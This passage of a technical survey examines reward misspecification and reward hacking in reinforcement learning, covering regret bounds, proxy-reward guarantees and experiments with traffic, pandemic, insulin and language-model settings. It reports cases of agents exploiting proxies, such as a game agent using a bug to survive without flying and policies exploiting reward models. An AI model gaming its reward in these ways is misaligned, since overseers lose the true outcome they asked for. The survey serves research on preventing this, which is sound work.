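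Suppose at most q states give false readings, whichever state the reading is about. The agent can then learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, readings from five states are enough, because at most two are false and the other three agree. Readings from four states might not be enough, because two could be true and two false. Once the agent has learned the true rewards, it can run UCRL2 on them, and its true regret again grows more slowly than time.

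The proof has the agent wander at random until it has made every observation, and limits the expected time to

4 · D · A^(2D) · S³ steps,

for diameter D, A actions and S states. That is 400,000 steps in the ten-state example, where D = 1 and A = 10. In the corridor of 31 rooms described earlier, with two actions, it is about 4 × 10²⁴. A less wasteful way of exploring would surely do better, but the theorem shows only that learning is possible.

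Its main assumption is that errors depend on where the agent observes from. This suits a broken sensor, but if five supervisors all judge a traffic policy by average speed, they will all make the same error. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their impossibility result still applies when errors are consistent across observers, and that handling mistaken human evaluations probably requires other assumptions.

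Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, make one such assumption, that the true reward changes gradually between neighbouring states while corruption produces sudden spikes. Their algorithm marks states whose rewards differ too much from those of other states and assigns them cautious reward estimates based on the trusted states. They tested it on a five-by-five grid where the goal had a reward of 10 and two corners had an observed reward of 11 but a true reward of 6. A standard learner went to a corner, with an observed return of 73 and a true return of 48. With the detector, the learner found the best policy, which has a true return of 64, but needed about 1.8 times as many episodes as a learner that saw the true rewards.

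The designer has to supply the distance measure under which the true reward is smooth, and a smooth error would go undetected. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead corrects the proxy using people's preferences between behaviours. It proves that true regret over T rounds is of order √T, up to logarithms, if the preferences follow a standard statistical model based on the true reward. Like decoupled feedback, this method adds a second source of information, and its guarantee depends on the quality of that source.

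### When the feedback is right but the model cannot fit it

The literature on regret bounds is larger for the other kind of misspecification, where the learner sees rewards that are right on average but no setting of its model reproduces them. Once the learner has found the best setting, more data can't reduce the remaining error. If that error is ε, regret over T rounds typically includes a term of order εT, in addition to the usual term that grows like √T. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) has a term of this sort in its bound for *contextual bandits*, where the learner sees some information about each case before it acts. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) has a squared version, Tε², in its estimation error.

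Li and Yang (2024), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to decision processes and let the model be badly wrong in some states, as long as its error is small on average. This doesn't conflict with the example of the rare overrated state, because they average over the states that policies visit, not over a fixed dataset. A policy that stayed in a badly modelled state would have a large average error.

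*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) shows how a poor model can make a learner unstable. In its example, each round brings a number x between 0 and 1. Option 1 has an average reward of 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while option 2 always has an average reward of 0.5. The learner fits a straight line to each option's rewards. With data from every x, the best line for option 1 crosses 0.5 at x = 0.5, so the learner makes the right choice every time even though the line fits badly. But it then tries option 1 almost only when x is above 0.5, where the average reward is always 1. The next line is therefore nearly flat and close to 1, and the learner starts to choose option 1 when x is below 0.5 too. Those mistakes provide the missing data, the line improves, and the cycle repeats. Average regret falls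 at first and then rises again.

Their remedy, Safe-FALCON, keeps a lower confidence bound on the reward of each earlier policy. If total reward drops below what a well-fitting model would allow, the algorithm returns to the earlier policy with the highest bound and stays with it. In the example, it detected the problem after the twelfth round of updates, and regret stopped rising. With K options and a model error of ε, the misfit adds regret of order ε√K·T over T rounds. For four options and an error of 0.05, that is 0.1 per round, ignoring constants. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that algorithms that rely on such a model can't improve on this rate in the worst case.

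The linear term disappears in easier cases. Banerjee and Gopalan (2026), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, find conditions under which ordinary algorithms have regret of order √T even if the model's error is very large. Suppose two options have rewards of 20 and 18, but the model assumes the first reward is three times the second, so it predicts 3θ and θ for some number θ. Data from the first option alone give θ = 6.7, data from the second alone give θ = 18, and any mixture gives a value in between. The best possible fit is still off by 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2 between the options. But θ is always positive, so the model always correctly ranks the first option higher.

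The general condition is that the fitted model ranks the best option first, whatever mixture of data the learner has collected. If the payoffs were 18 and 20, the same model would choose the worse option every time and lose 2 per round forever. Whether the condition holds depends on the true payoffs, so a learner can't assume it. Banerjee and Gopalan suggest that it explains why reinforcement learning with crude models often works in practice.

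An error that is the same for every action is also harmless, since it doesn't affect which action looks best. Lee and colleagues therefore fit the differences between rewards instead of the rewards themselves. This reduced regret by 10% to 24% when they used it to choose among a language model's answers, with 512 scored answers per training prompt. But fitting the rewards directly worked better in a simulation where the reward model was correct and the data contained few useful comparisons.

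*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Tajdini and colleagues, 2024) covers both kinds of misspecification. The learner sees corrupted rewards, but its regret is measured on the uncorrupted ones. With d features, T rounds and total corruption C on the actions the learner takes, the best achievable regret is of order d√T + dC, up to logarithms. If someone falsifies 100 rewards by up to 1 each and d is 5, the extra regret is of order 500, whether the learner runs for ten thousand rounds or a million. But a misspecified reward is wrong in every round, so C grows in proportion to T, and so does the dC term.

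They also prove that the linear term vanishes if each action's error is proportional to how far that action falls short of the best one, provided the errors aren't too large. The model is then exactly right about the best action. It is reasonable to hope for this from a model that fits good actions well, but the result is of little use for a proxy such as the boat-race score, where a large error makes a bad action look best.

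The methods for handling a poor model don't help with a wrong reward, because they measure success by the observed reward. In the headline example, two averages describe the clicks perfectly, so the model has no misfit and the extra regret from misfit is zero, but readers still lose 0.3 per visit. The click rate would hold steady at about 60%, which would not trigger Safe-FALCON's return to an earlier policy. A richer model, the usual fix for misfit, would only predict clicks more accurately. The website would have to ask its readers in order to learn that B is the better headline.

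## What does a baseline guarantee certify when the reward is wrong?

A safe policy improvement method that optimises a proxy certifies improvement only in the proxy. Suppose the news website from the previous section has been showing headlines A and B equally often and has half a million records of each. Their click rates are 60% and 50%, so the baseline gets 0.55 clicks per visit. SPIBB has plenty of data on both headlines, so it switches entirely to A. The gain of 0.05 clicks per visit is practically certain, because the gap between the headlines' click rates is about a hundred times its standard error. But A is worth only 0.2 to readers and B is worth 0.5, so the true value per visit falls from 0.35 to 0.2.

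More records would only make this loss more certain. The threshold in SPIBB guards against imprecise estimates, and the website's estimates of its click rates are almost perfect.

### What is safe under every reward

Suppose the designers know only that the true reward lies between 0 and 1. For every candidate reward R, the reversed reward 1 − R is then also a candidate. With returns scaled as before,

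J(π, 1 − R) = 1 − J(π, R),

so any gain over the baseline under R is an equal loss under 1 − R. A policy that is no worse than the baseline under both must have exactly the baseline's return under both.

Now take the reward that pays 1 for a particular action in a particular state and 0 for everything else. A policy's return under this reward is the share of time it spends taking that action in that state, so a safe policy must match the baseline's share. The same argument works for every state and action, so the only policies that are no worse than the baseline under every reward are those with the baseline's occupancy measure.

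This means that even designers who know nothing about the true reward can guarantee doing no worse than the baseline by copying it. Everitt and colleagues' No Free Lunch theorem showed that no policy can guarantee them low regret. In the theorem's house-robot example, a copy of the baseline does as well as the baseline whether showering or baking is the valuable activity, but no policy can keep its regret below 50 in both cases.

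An exact copy of the baseline may not be available. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners whose set of possible policies doesn't include the expert's, and aims for a policy that does well under any reward in a given class. If rewards are between 0 and 1, a near copy that spends 1% of its time on different states or actions loses at most 0.01 in average reward per step. But a copy gains nothing over the baseline, and to certify a gain, the designers need to know something about how the proxy relates to the true reward.

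### Proxies that never mislead

Ideally, we would know that raising the proxy never lowers the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, but hackable if the robot can also randomise. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward.

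Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. On any set of policies that contains some policy together with all small variations on it, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because return is a weighted sum of occupancies, so each reward defines a direction in which changing the occupancies raises return. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. The result also holds when the set is restricted to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, because those sets also contain such variations.

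For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists if the policies' occupancies don't all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added that condition to the original theorem. It also proved a similar impossibility result for wrong models of how the world responds to actions, which may hold even for a finite list of policies. Even when an unhackable proxy exists, a designer who can't write down the true reward can't check whether a given proxy is unhackable.

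Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts any misranked pair, including pairs that optimisation would never reach. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to come across a way to stop climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue it.

A baseline guarantee is a weaker requirement, since it compares each new policy only with the baseline, but the argument about directions still applies. If the baseline takes every action with some probability, small changes to its behaviour are possible in any direction. Unless the two rewards agree completely, one of those changes raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A certificate can still limit the size of the loss or identify which changes are safe.

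### Limiting the loss by the size of the error

If the proxy is nearly right everywhere, a large enough proxy gain guarantees a true gain. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use this to justify training a language model on a reward that they extract from the model itself. For a task of H steps, with rewards simply added up,

true gain ≥ proxy gain − 2H × (largest error in the reward of any single step).

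The proof starts from the difference between the true gain and the proxy gain, which equals the sum, over all states and actions, of the error times the change in the expected number of visits. Each policy makes H visits in total, so the absolute values of these changes sum to at most 2H. For an answer of 200 tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time) and errors of at most 0.01 per token, the penalty is 2 × 200 × 0.01 = 4. A proxy gain of 5 therefore guarantees a true gain of at least 1, but a proxy gain of 3 is too small to guarantee any improvement.

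In the headline example the bound is much too loose. The proxy overrates A by 0.4 and is right about B, so the bound is 0.05 − 0.8 = −0.75, while the actual change is −0.15. Two refinements close the gap. Since a uniform error is harmless, only the *range* M of the errors matters, which is 0.4 here. And errors matter only to the extent that behaviour changes. If D is the share of behaviour that the new policy moves from some actions to others, then

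true gain ≥ proxy gain − M × D.

The website moves half of its visits from B to A, so the bound is 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.15, which is exactly the loss that occurs.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a version for language models that replaces D with √(KL/2), where KL is the KL divergence of the new behaviour from the old. For the website, the KL divergence is 0.69 and the bound is −0.19. The same inequality applies whether the change comes from retraining a model, selecting among its answers or rewriting its prompt, but the limit has to be on the change in behaviour, because a small edit to a prompt can change behaviour a great deal.

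All these penalties except the first shrink as the new policy gets closer to the baseline, but the proxy gain shrinks too. If the website showed A 55% of the time instead of always, the proxy gain would be 0.005 and the bound −0.015, both a tenth of what they were. A smaller step in the same direction reduces the possible loss, but it can't guarantee a gain when the full step doesn't.

### Correlation under the baseline

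Real proxies can be very wrong in places, so a bound on the largest error is often useless. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they are used to. Among ordinary drivers, for instance, faster traffic means shorter commutes. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the baseline visits, each weighted by how often it occurs. The two rewards may differ by any amount on states and actions that the baseline never visits.

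The distance that matters here is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures,

χ² = Σ (μ_π(s, a) − μ_b(s, a))² / μ_b(s, a),

which is the coverage C of the previous section minus 1. If a policy keeps only a share p of the baseline's behaviour and drops the rest, without changing the proportions in what it keeps, then χ² = 1/p − 1. Keeping half gives a divergence of 1, and keeping an eleventh gives 10.

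Let σ_R and σ_R̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the baseline. The theorem is that, for every policy that does only things the baseline sometimes does,

**true gain / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].**

The proof has three steps:

1. Standardise both rewards, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the baseline. A correlation of r then means that proxy = r × true + √(1 − r²) × noise, where the noise also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward.
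2. Average this equation over the new policy's behaviour. The averages of the two rewards are now the gains in standard deviations. The average of the noise is the sum of (μ_π − μ_b) × noise, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits to √χ².
3. The proxy gain is therefore at most r × true gain + √((1 − r²) χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

Suppose r = 0.9 and the policy gains one standard deviation on the proxy. With a divergence of 1, the theorem certifies a true gain of at least 0.63 standard deviations. With a divergence of 10, the bound is −0.42, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound reaches zero at a divergence of about 5.3.

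To see how it separates good changes from bad ones, suppose the website now publishes three kinds of story:

| Story | Share under the baseline | Proxy (clicks) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Dull | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Hoax | 1% | 2 | −1 |

The correlation is 0.83, because clicks match the true reward on 99% of stories. A policy of publishing only solid stories has a proxy gain of 0.93 standard deviations and a divergence of about 1. The theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.45, and the actual gain is 0.99. Publishing only hoaxes has a much larger proxy gain of 2.9, but its divergence is 99, so the lower bound on the true change is −3.1, and the actual change is −2.9.

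Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose maximising the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The baseline has zero gain and zero divergence, so the best policy under this objective always has a bound of at least zero. If r is right and the optimiser succeeds, that policy does no worse than the baseline on average under the true reward, though the theorem doesn't limit rare disasters. This is a safe-policy-improvement guarantee that holds even when the proxy reward is wrong. It also limits true regret, because the new policy's regret equals the baseline's regret minus the improvement. If the baseline is within 0.8 standard deviations of the true optimum, a certified gain of 0.63 puts the new policy within 0.17.

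Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r. With g for the proxy gain in standard deviations, it is

r g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

In the example with r = 0.9 and g = 1, this raises the certified gain at a divergence of 1 from 0.63 to 0.9, but hardly changes the bound at a divergence of 10. The two bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, so the simpler theorem certifies every policy that can be certified from r alone, though it understates their gains.

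Neither bound covers a policy that does something the baseline never does. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't constrain rewards for such behavior, so in the worst case the true reward could be arbitrarily low. Training can still produce such policies. Laidlaw and colleagues' method estimates the divergence with a neural network, and Liu and colleagues found that some of the resulting policies did things the baseline never does, because the network had too little training to detect them.

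### When the bound can't certify a real improvement

For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy beats the baseline on both rewards, yet no policy has a bound above zero. For r = 0.5, the problem is equivalent to this one. Two thirds of a clinic's patients can have treatment A or B, and the baseline chooses between them by tossing a coin. The other third can have neither. The last column adds a second possible true reward.

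| Patient gets | Share under the baseline | Proxy | True reward in their problem | Another possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Giving A to every treatable patient raises the proxy by 1/3 and the true reward by 2/3, but the bound is negative. It has to be, because the reward in the last column also has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy, and the same change lowers that reward by 1/3. Someone who knows only that r = 0.5 can't tell which of the two is the true reward.

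The overall correlation mixes two things: how well the proxy compares treatments, and how well it compares patients. Only the first matters for choosing a treatment. Among treatable patients the proxy agrees perfectly with the first true reward and disagrees perfectly with the second. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) has an exact result based on this narrower kind of agreement. It analyses a simple training method, which keeps the baseline's successful runs and imitates the actions in them. If a proxy decides which runs count as successful, the true improvement in a given state, divided by the improvement that the right definition of success would have brought, equals

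(relative spread of the proxy's success rates / relative spread of the true ones) × correlation.

The spreads measure how much the chance of success differs between actions, and the correlation is between the true and proxy advantages of the actions in that state. With twice the spread and a correlation of 0.6, the proxy does 1.2 times as well as the right definition. With a negative correlation, the change does harm. The formula describes changing one decision at a time and following the baseline afterwards, so it doesn't by itself certify a whole new policy.

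Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for any r, however low, there is some problem where the bound is positive and the policy that maximises the bound is optimal under the true reward.

### Why a limit on action probabilities is not enough

Developers of chatbots usually penalise changes in action probabilities rather than in occupancy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that such penalties cannot guarantee improvement in general. For every divergence in a broad family that includes KL and chi-squared, and every way of scaling it, there is a problem with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy scores better than the baseline after the penalty but earns less true reward.

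In the construction with r = 0.5, the agent spends three quarters of its time in places where the two rewards agree. It spends the remaining quarter in a good room, with a true reward of 1, or in a bad room reached through a one-way door, with a true reward of −1. The proxy swaps these two values. With γ = 0.99, the baseline goes through the door with a probability of 1% per step and spends 12.5% of its discounted time in each room. A policy that raises the probability to 2% spends 8.3% of its discounted time in the good room and 16.7% in the bad one. It gains 0.083 on the proxy and loses the same amount on the true reward.

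The average KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is only about 0.0003, so a KL penalty would need a coefficient above 250 to cancel the proxy gain. The coefficient would have to be even larger if γ were closer to 1 and the chance of using the door were correspondingly smaller. The occupancy penalty in the theorem is at least 0.14, more than the proxy gain, so the bound correctly gives no certificate. Laidlaw and colleagues also generally found occupancy penalties more effective in simulations.

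Chatbots that give a single answer to a single prompt are an exception. The answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so limiting the probabilities of answers also limits occupancy. For KL divergence, this is still true if each token counts as a separate action. It generally isn't true when a model holds a conversation or uses tools, because its actions then affect what it sees next.

### Where the correlation would come from

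Nobody can compute r without the true reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it, and note that Laidlaw and colleagues' method used the value that gave the best *true* return, which would be impossible to identify in practice.

The correlation r depends only on how the baseline behaves, so experts could estimate it by rating a sample of that behaviour, but the sample may miss rare failures. On the website, a random sample of 100 stories has a 37% chance of containing no hoax. Clicks and ratings would then match perfectly, the estimate of r would be 1, and the penalty would vanish. The bound would appear to certify a gain of about three standard deviations for publishing only hoaxes. If hoaxes were 1 in 10,000 stories, r would be 0.998, and even a sample of 10,000 would have a 37% chance of containing none. The small difference between 0.998 and 1 matters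 because the divergence of the hoax policy multiplies it by about 10,000.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* proposes sampling outputs that optimisation might favour under any reward close to the proxy, and using expert ratings of them to correct the proxy before training. The paper compares this with rating ordinary outputs in a simple setting with one good output and K bad ones, all of which the proxy overrates. Suppose K is 100 and the original model produces a bad output once in 1,000 tries. About 1,500 ratings from the new method are enough to correct every error with 95% confidence. With 71,000 ratings of ordinary outputs, there is still at least a 95% chance that the trained model gives a bad output more than a tenth of the time, and under strong optimisation it gives one almost every time. The new method assumes that the true reward lies within a set distance of the proxy, which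 according to the paper "typically cannot be verified".

Another reply is to compare the policies directly instead of relying on the correlation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trains a policy on the proxy and asks people to compare its runs with those of a trusted reference policy. Where people disagree with the proxy, the method mostly lowers the reward of the run they liked less, on the assumption that harmful errors are usually overestimates. It then retrains and repeats. This directly tests the comparison with a reference policy that a baseline guarantee concerns, and it finds rare errors because the optimised policy makes them common. But it requires running the suspect policy, which is easy in a traffic simulator and hard to justify on patients. The people comparing the runs must also be able to recognise the better one.

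### Changes that every possible answer supports

Designers who can't find a single number like r may still rule out some possibilities. Lin and Syrgkanis study this for small changes to a quantity such as a price or a dose in *Policy Improvement with Terrible but Valid Instruments* (2026). Past doses are a poor guide to a dose's effect, because doctors may give more to sicker patients. An *instrument* is something that shifts the dose but has no other connection with the outcome, such as a random reminder to doctors. A weak instrument leaves many dose–response curves consistent with the data.

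Suppose a hospital treats two equally large groups of patients. We know from the data that a slightly higher dose helps the first group by 1 per unit, but the effect on the second group could be anything from +3 to −3 per unit. If the hospital trusts the +3 estimate, it will raise the first group's dose by one small unit and the second group's by three. If the true effect is −3, the combined effect is 1 − 9 = −8. Lin and Syrgkanis instead choose the possible response with the smallest average squared slope, which here is 1 for the first group and 0 for the second. The hospital then raises only the first group's dose and gains 1 whatever the true effect on the second group is.

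This choice provably never does harm, for small enough changes, as long as any mixture of two possible responses is also possible. The chosen response is then the point in the set nearest to zero, and every other point lies at least as far in the same direction. The more common rule picks the response with the smallest values, and that response's slope can point the wrong way. If the set includes a response with no slope, the guaranteed gain is zero and the method keeps the status quo. This also happens when R and 1 − R are both possible, because their average is a constant reward.

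With limited data, Lin and Syrgkanis's main estimator needs an upper limit on how badly the model class fits the true response, which they admit is hard to state in practice. A simpler version requires only that the model class's closest fit to the true response match the data better than a response of zero everywhere. But both versions measure improvement by the recorded outcome, so if the hospital records how soon patients leave instead of how well they recover, the method will certify earlier discharges as an improvement.

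## Do policies held close to a baseline in fact beat it on the true reward?

In a simulator, researchers can write down both the true reward and a proxy, train a policy on the proxy, and measure its true reward. Pan and colleagues did this in 2022 with nine proxies in four environments: road traffic, the COVID-19 pandemic, insulin dosing for a diabetes patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained policy networks of different sizes. The largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

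With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of these cases it fell suddenly at a certain network size, because the policy switched to a different strategy. In traffic, for example, only the larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. In the pandemic simulator, the proxy counted health and economic costs but not political ones. Larger networks imposed restrictions before many people were in intensive care. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but a real government might have faced unrest over restrictions with no visible reason. Tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning of either change. In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated.

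The other four proxies caused no such drop. One of them rewarded the Riverraid plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive for ever without flying. So whether an error in the reward does harm depends partly on which strategies the optimiser can find.

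Pan and colleagues compared strong agents with weaker ones trained on the same proxy, so a fall in true reward in their experiments doesn't show whether the strong agents did worse than existing practice.

### Five environments with a baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues made that comparison using the same traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators, plus a language model and a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. The insulin proxy prioritized the cost of insulin, while the true reward measured the patient's health. In the gridworld, the proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there.

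The baselines differed in quality. The traffic baseline imitated a standard model of human driving, and the insulin baseline imitated a controller tuned by the simulator's designers. The pandemic baseline imitated a mix of hand-written strategies and strategies governments had used. For the gridworld, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its moves random to leave room for improvement.

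They trained policies on each proxy with and without a penalty for moving away from the baseline. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Environment | Baseline | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
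| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The policy did worse than the baseline in every simulated environment without a penalty, and better in all of them with the best penalty. In insulin dosing, the baseline's regret is about 29 if we take the last column as the optimum. The unpenalised policy fell 526 below the baseline, so it lost 18 times as much as there was to gain. In traffic, it lost about 41 times the possible gain.

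The best penalty recovered about 86% of the available gain in insulin dosing and 84% in traffic, but only about a fifth in pandemic control. The pandemic baseline was much further from the best known policy, and a policy that has to stay close to a mediocre baseline probably can't improve much. In the gridworld, the penalised policy even beat the one trained on the true reward. The last column therefore shows a policy that training found, which may not be optimal, so the baselines' true regrets could be larger.

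Penalties on occupancy gave the best results in the four environments other than the language model. A penalty on action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement, for the reasons given in the previous section, and in two environments it produced no clear one. Its best result in insulin dosing was −73.4, slightly below the baseline. In pandemic control its best result was −12.20, which beat the baseline by 0.06, no more than the typical spread between runs. In the gridworld it gained 0.47, compared with 3.31 for the best occupancy penalty. It came close to the best occupancy penalty only in traffic, where it scored −1.29.

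### Choosing the penalty without seeing the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty, which a designer with only the proxy can't do. But they also report results for up to fourteen strengths of each penalty, so readers can check how a strength fixed in advance would have performed.

According to their theorem on correlated proxies, if the correlation is r, the penalty on √χ² should have a strength of √(1 − r²), measured in standard deviations of the proxy under the baseline. A strength of 1 is therefore enough for any positive r, while 0.2 is enough only if r is at least 0.98. The next table gives median true rewards, in the same units as before, for the chi-squared penalty on occupancies of states and actions.

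| Strength | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164 | 0.53 |
| 0.02 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93 | 9.04 |
| 0.1 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55 | 9.16 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −48 | 9.17 |
| 0.5 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −51 | 8.61 |
| 1 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113 | 7.99 |
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −73 | 5.86 |

A designer who had settled on 0.1 or 0.2 for every environment would have beaten all four baselines, though only narrowly in pandemic control. This is better evidence for the method than the best results alone, but nobody knew beforehand that these were the right values. The margin for error was also small in traffic, where the results at 0.1 varied so much that at least one of the five runs must have gone badly wrong, and at 0.05 the typical run did too.

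A penalty that was too strong usually did less harm than one that was too weak, since it mostly just reduced the gain. The exception was insulin dosing, where the policy trained with a penalty strength of 1 ended about 40 below the baseline. The theorem implies that, at this strength, the policy with the highest penalised score does no worse than the baseline, as long as it takes only actions the baseline sometimes takes. Either the trained policy took an action the baseline never takes, or the training failed to find the policy with the highest penalised score, perhaps because the neural network's estimate of the divergence was wrong. The theorem assumes an ideal optimiser, so a policy trained by a real one can do worse than the baseline even when the penalty is strong enough.

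For the language model, the proxy was a reward model built on a network of 70 million parameters, and the "true" reward was a reward model with 8 billion. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on the larger one because they found that a policy could exploit it too. The score of 16.94 therefore comes from a better but still imperfect reward model.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's. A win rate of 50% would mean no change. With a chi-squared penalty, the trained model won 52.8% of the time in the median run and at least 52.0% in every run. With the usual KL penalty, the median was 51.5%, but one of the five runs won only 11.9% of the time. A developer who trained just once with the KL penalty could have ended up with a much worse model than the original.

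### Good behaviour learned from wrong rewards

Laidlaw and colleagues' policies could try actions in a simulator during training. Offline methods, which learn only from records, sometimes need no useful reward at all. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in recorded control tasks with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, then trained standard offline algorithms on the altered records. The table gives true scores on three of the datasets for ATAC, the pessimistic actor–critic method described earlier. The hopper is a one-legged robot that should move forward without falling, and the cheetah is a running robot that can't fall.

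| Records | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Cheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the first dataset, all three wrong rewards gave better results than the right one. ATAC beat the recorded behaviour on fourteen of the fifteen datasets of this kind when every reward was zero, and on thirteen when the rewards were reversed.

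The explanation lies in both the algorithm's pessimism and the way people collect data. A pessimistic algorithm treats anything outside the data as potentially terrible. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Staying within the data forever is then worth −100. With Li and colleagues' settings, the critic can value leaving the data as low as −200, so the agent learns to stay within it even though every step there is penalised. They call this a survival instinct.

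In the hopper data, the recording stops when the robot falls, so a policy that stays within the recorded data keeps the robot upright. The recorded policy lasted 457 steps on average, while ATAC trained on the reversed reward lasted 998 out of a possible 1,000. A hopper that stays up that long has usually also moved forward, so it gets a high true score.

This result is consistent with the point that any gain under a reward is a loss under its reverse, because ATAC did lose on the reward it was given. It survived longer and moved further than the recorded policy, so it collected more penalties. Li and colleagues had removed the falls from the altered records, so ATAC didn't learn that falling would end the penalties. If the falls had stayed in, the agent could have fallen over and still remained within the data.

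Li and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the learned policy has small regret on the true reward under two main conditions. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough, and the data must have what they call a positive bias, meaning that any policy that does well on the wrong reward while staying within the recorded data is also nearly optimal on the true reward. The theorem compares the learned policy with the best policy, whereas the experiments mainly compare it with recorded behaviour.

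The second condition fails for the cheetah. Every recorded run lasts 1,000 steps, so staying within the data doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones. In the mixed cheetah data, all three wrong rewards gave results well below the recorded behaviour. Wider data can also weaken the effect. The second hopper dataset comes from many policies and contains more ways of surviving, so the reward has more influence on which one the agent picks. With the true reward, this raised ATAC's score from 84.8 to 101.5, but with the wrong rewards the scores fell.

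Not every offline algorithm was pessimistic enough. On records of a mediocre two-legged walker, a popular method called CQL scored 81.4 when trained on the true reward but 2.0 when trained on zero rewards, compared with 62.0 for the recorded behavior. Li and colleagues also used the true score to tune the degree of pessimism for each dataset and reward, an advantage Laidlaw and colleagues also had.

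These results make benchmark scores harder to interpret, because the reward may have contributed little when an offline method beats the recorded behaviour on hopper data. The bias in real data can also be harmful. If a hospital's records contain only treatments that neglect one group of patients, a pessimistic method will tend to continue the neglect, and Li and colleagues warn that new reward labels can't easily correct it.

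### Pessimism and flat optima in language models

For language models, some recent methods try to detect where the reward model is unreliable instead of holding the whole policy close to the baseline. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-N selection. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The prediction tends to be poor on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward model's score. In one case, this moved a long but wrong answer from the top of the reward model's ranking of 1,000 answers to 996th.

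They tested a model with 3 billion parameters on three sets of problems and counted correct answers. In the table, "peak" is the best accuracy at any N from 1 to 512, and the other columns show accuracy at N = 512.

| Problems | Plain, peak | Plain | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
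| Mixed hard reasoning | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

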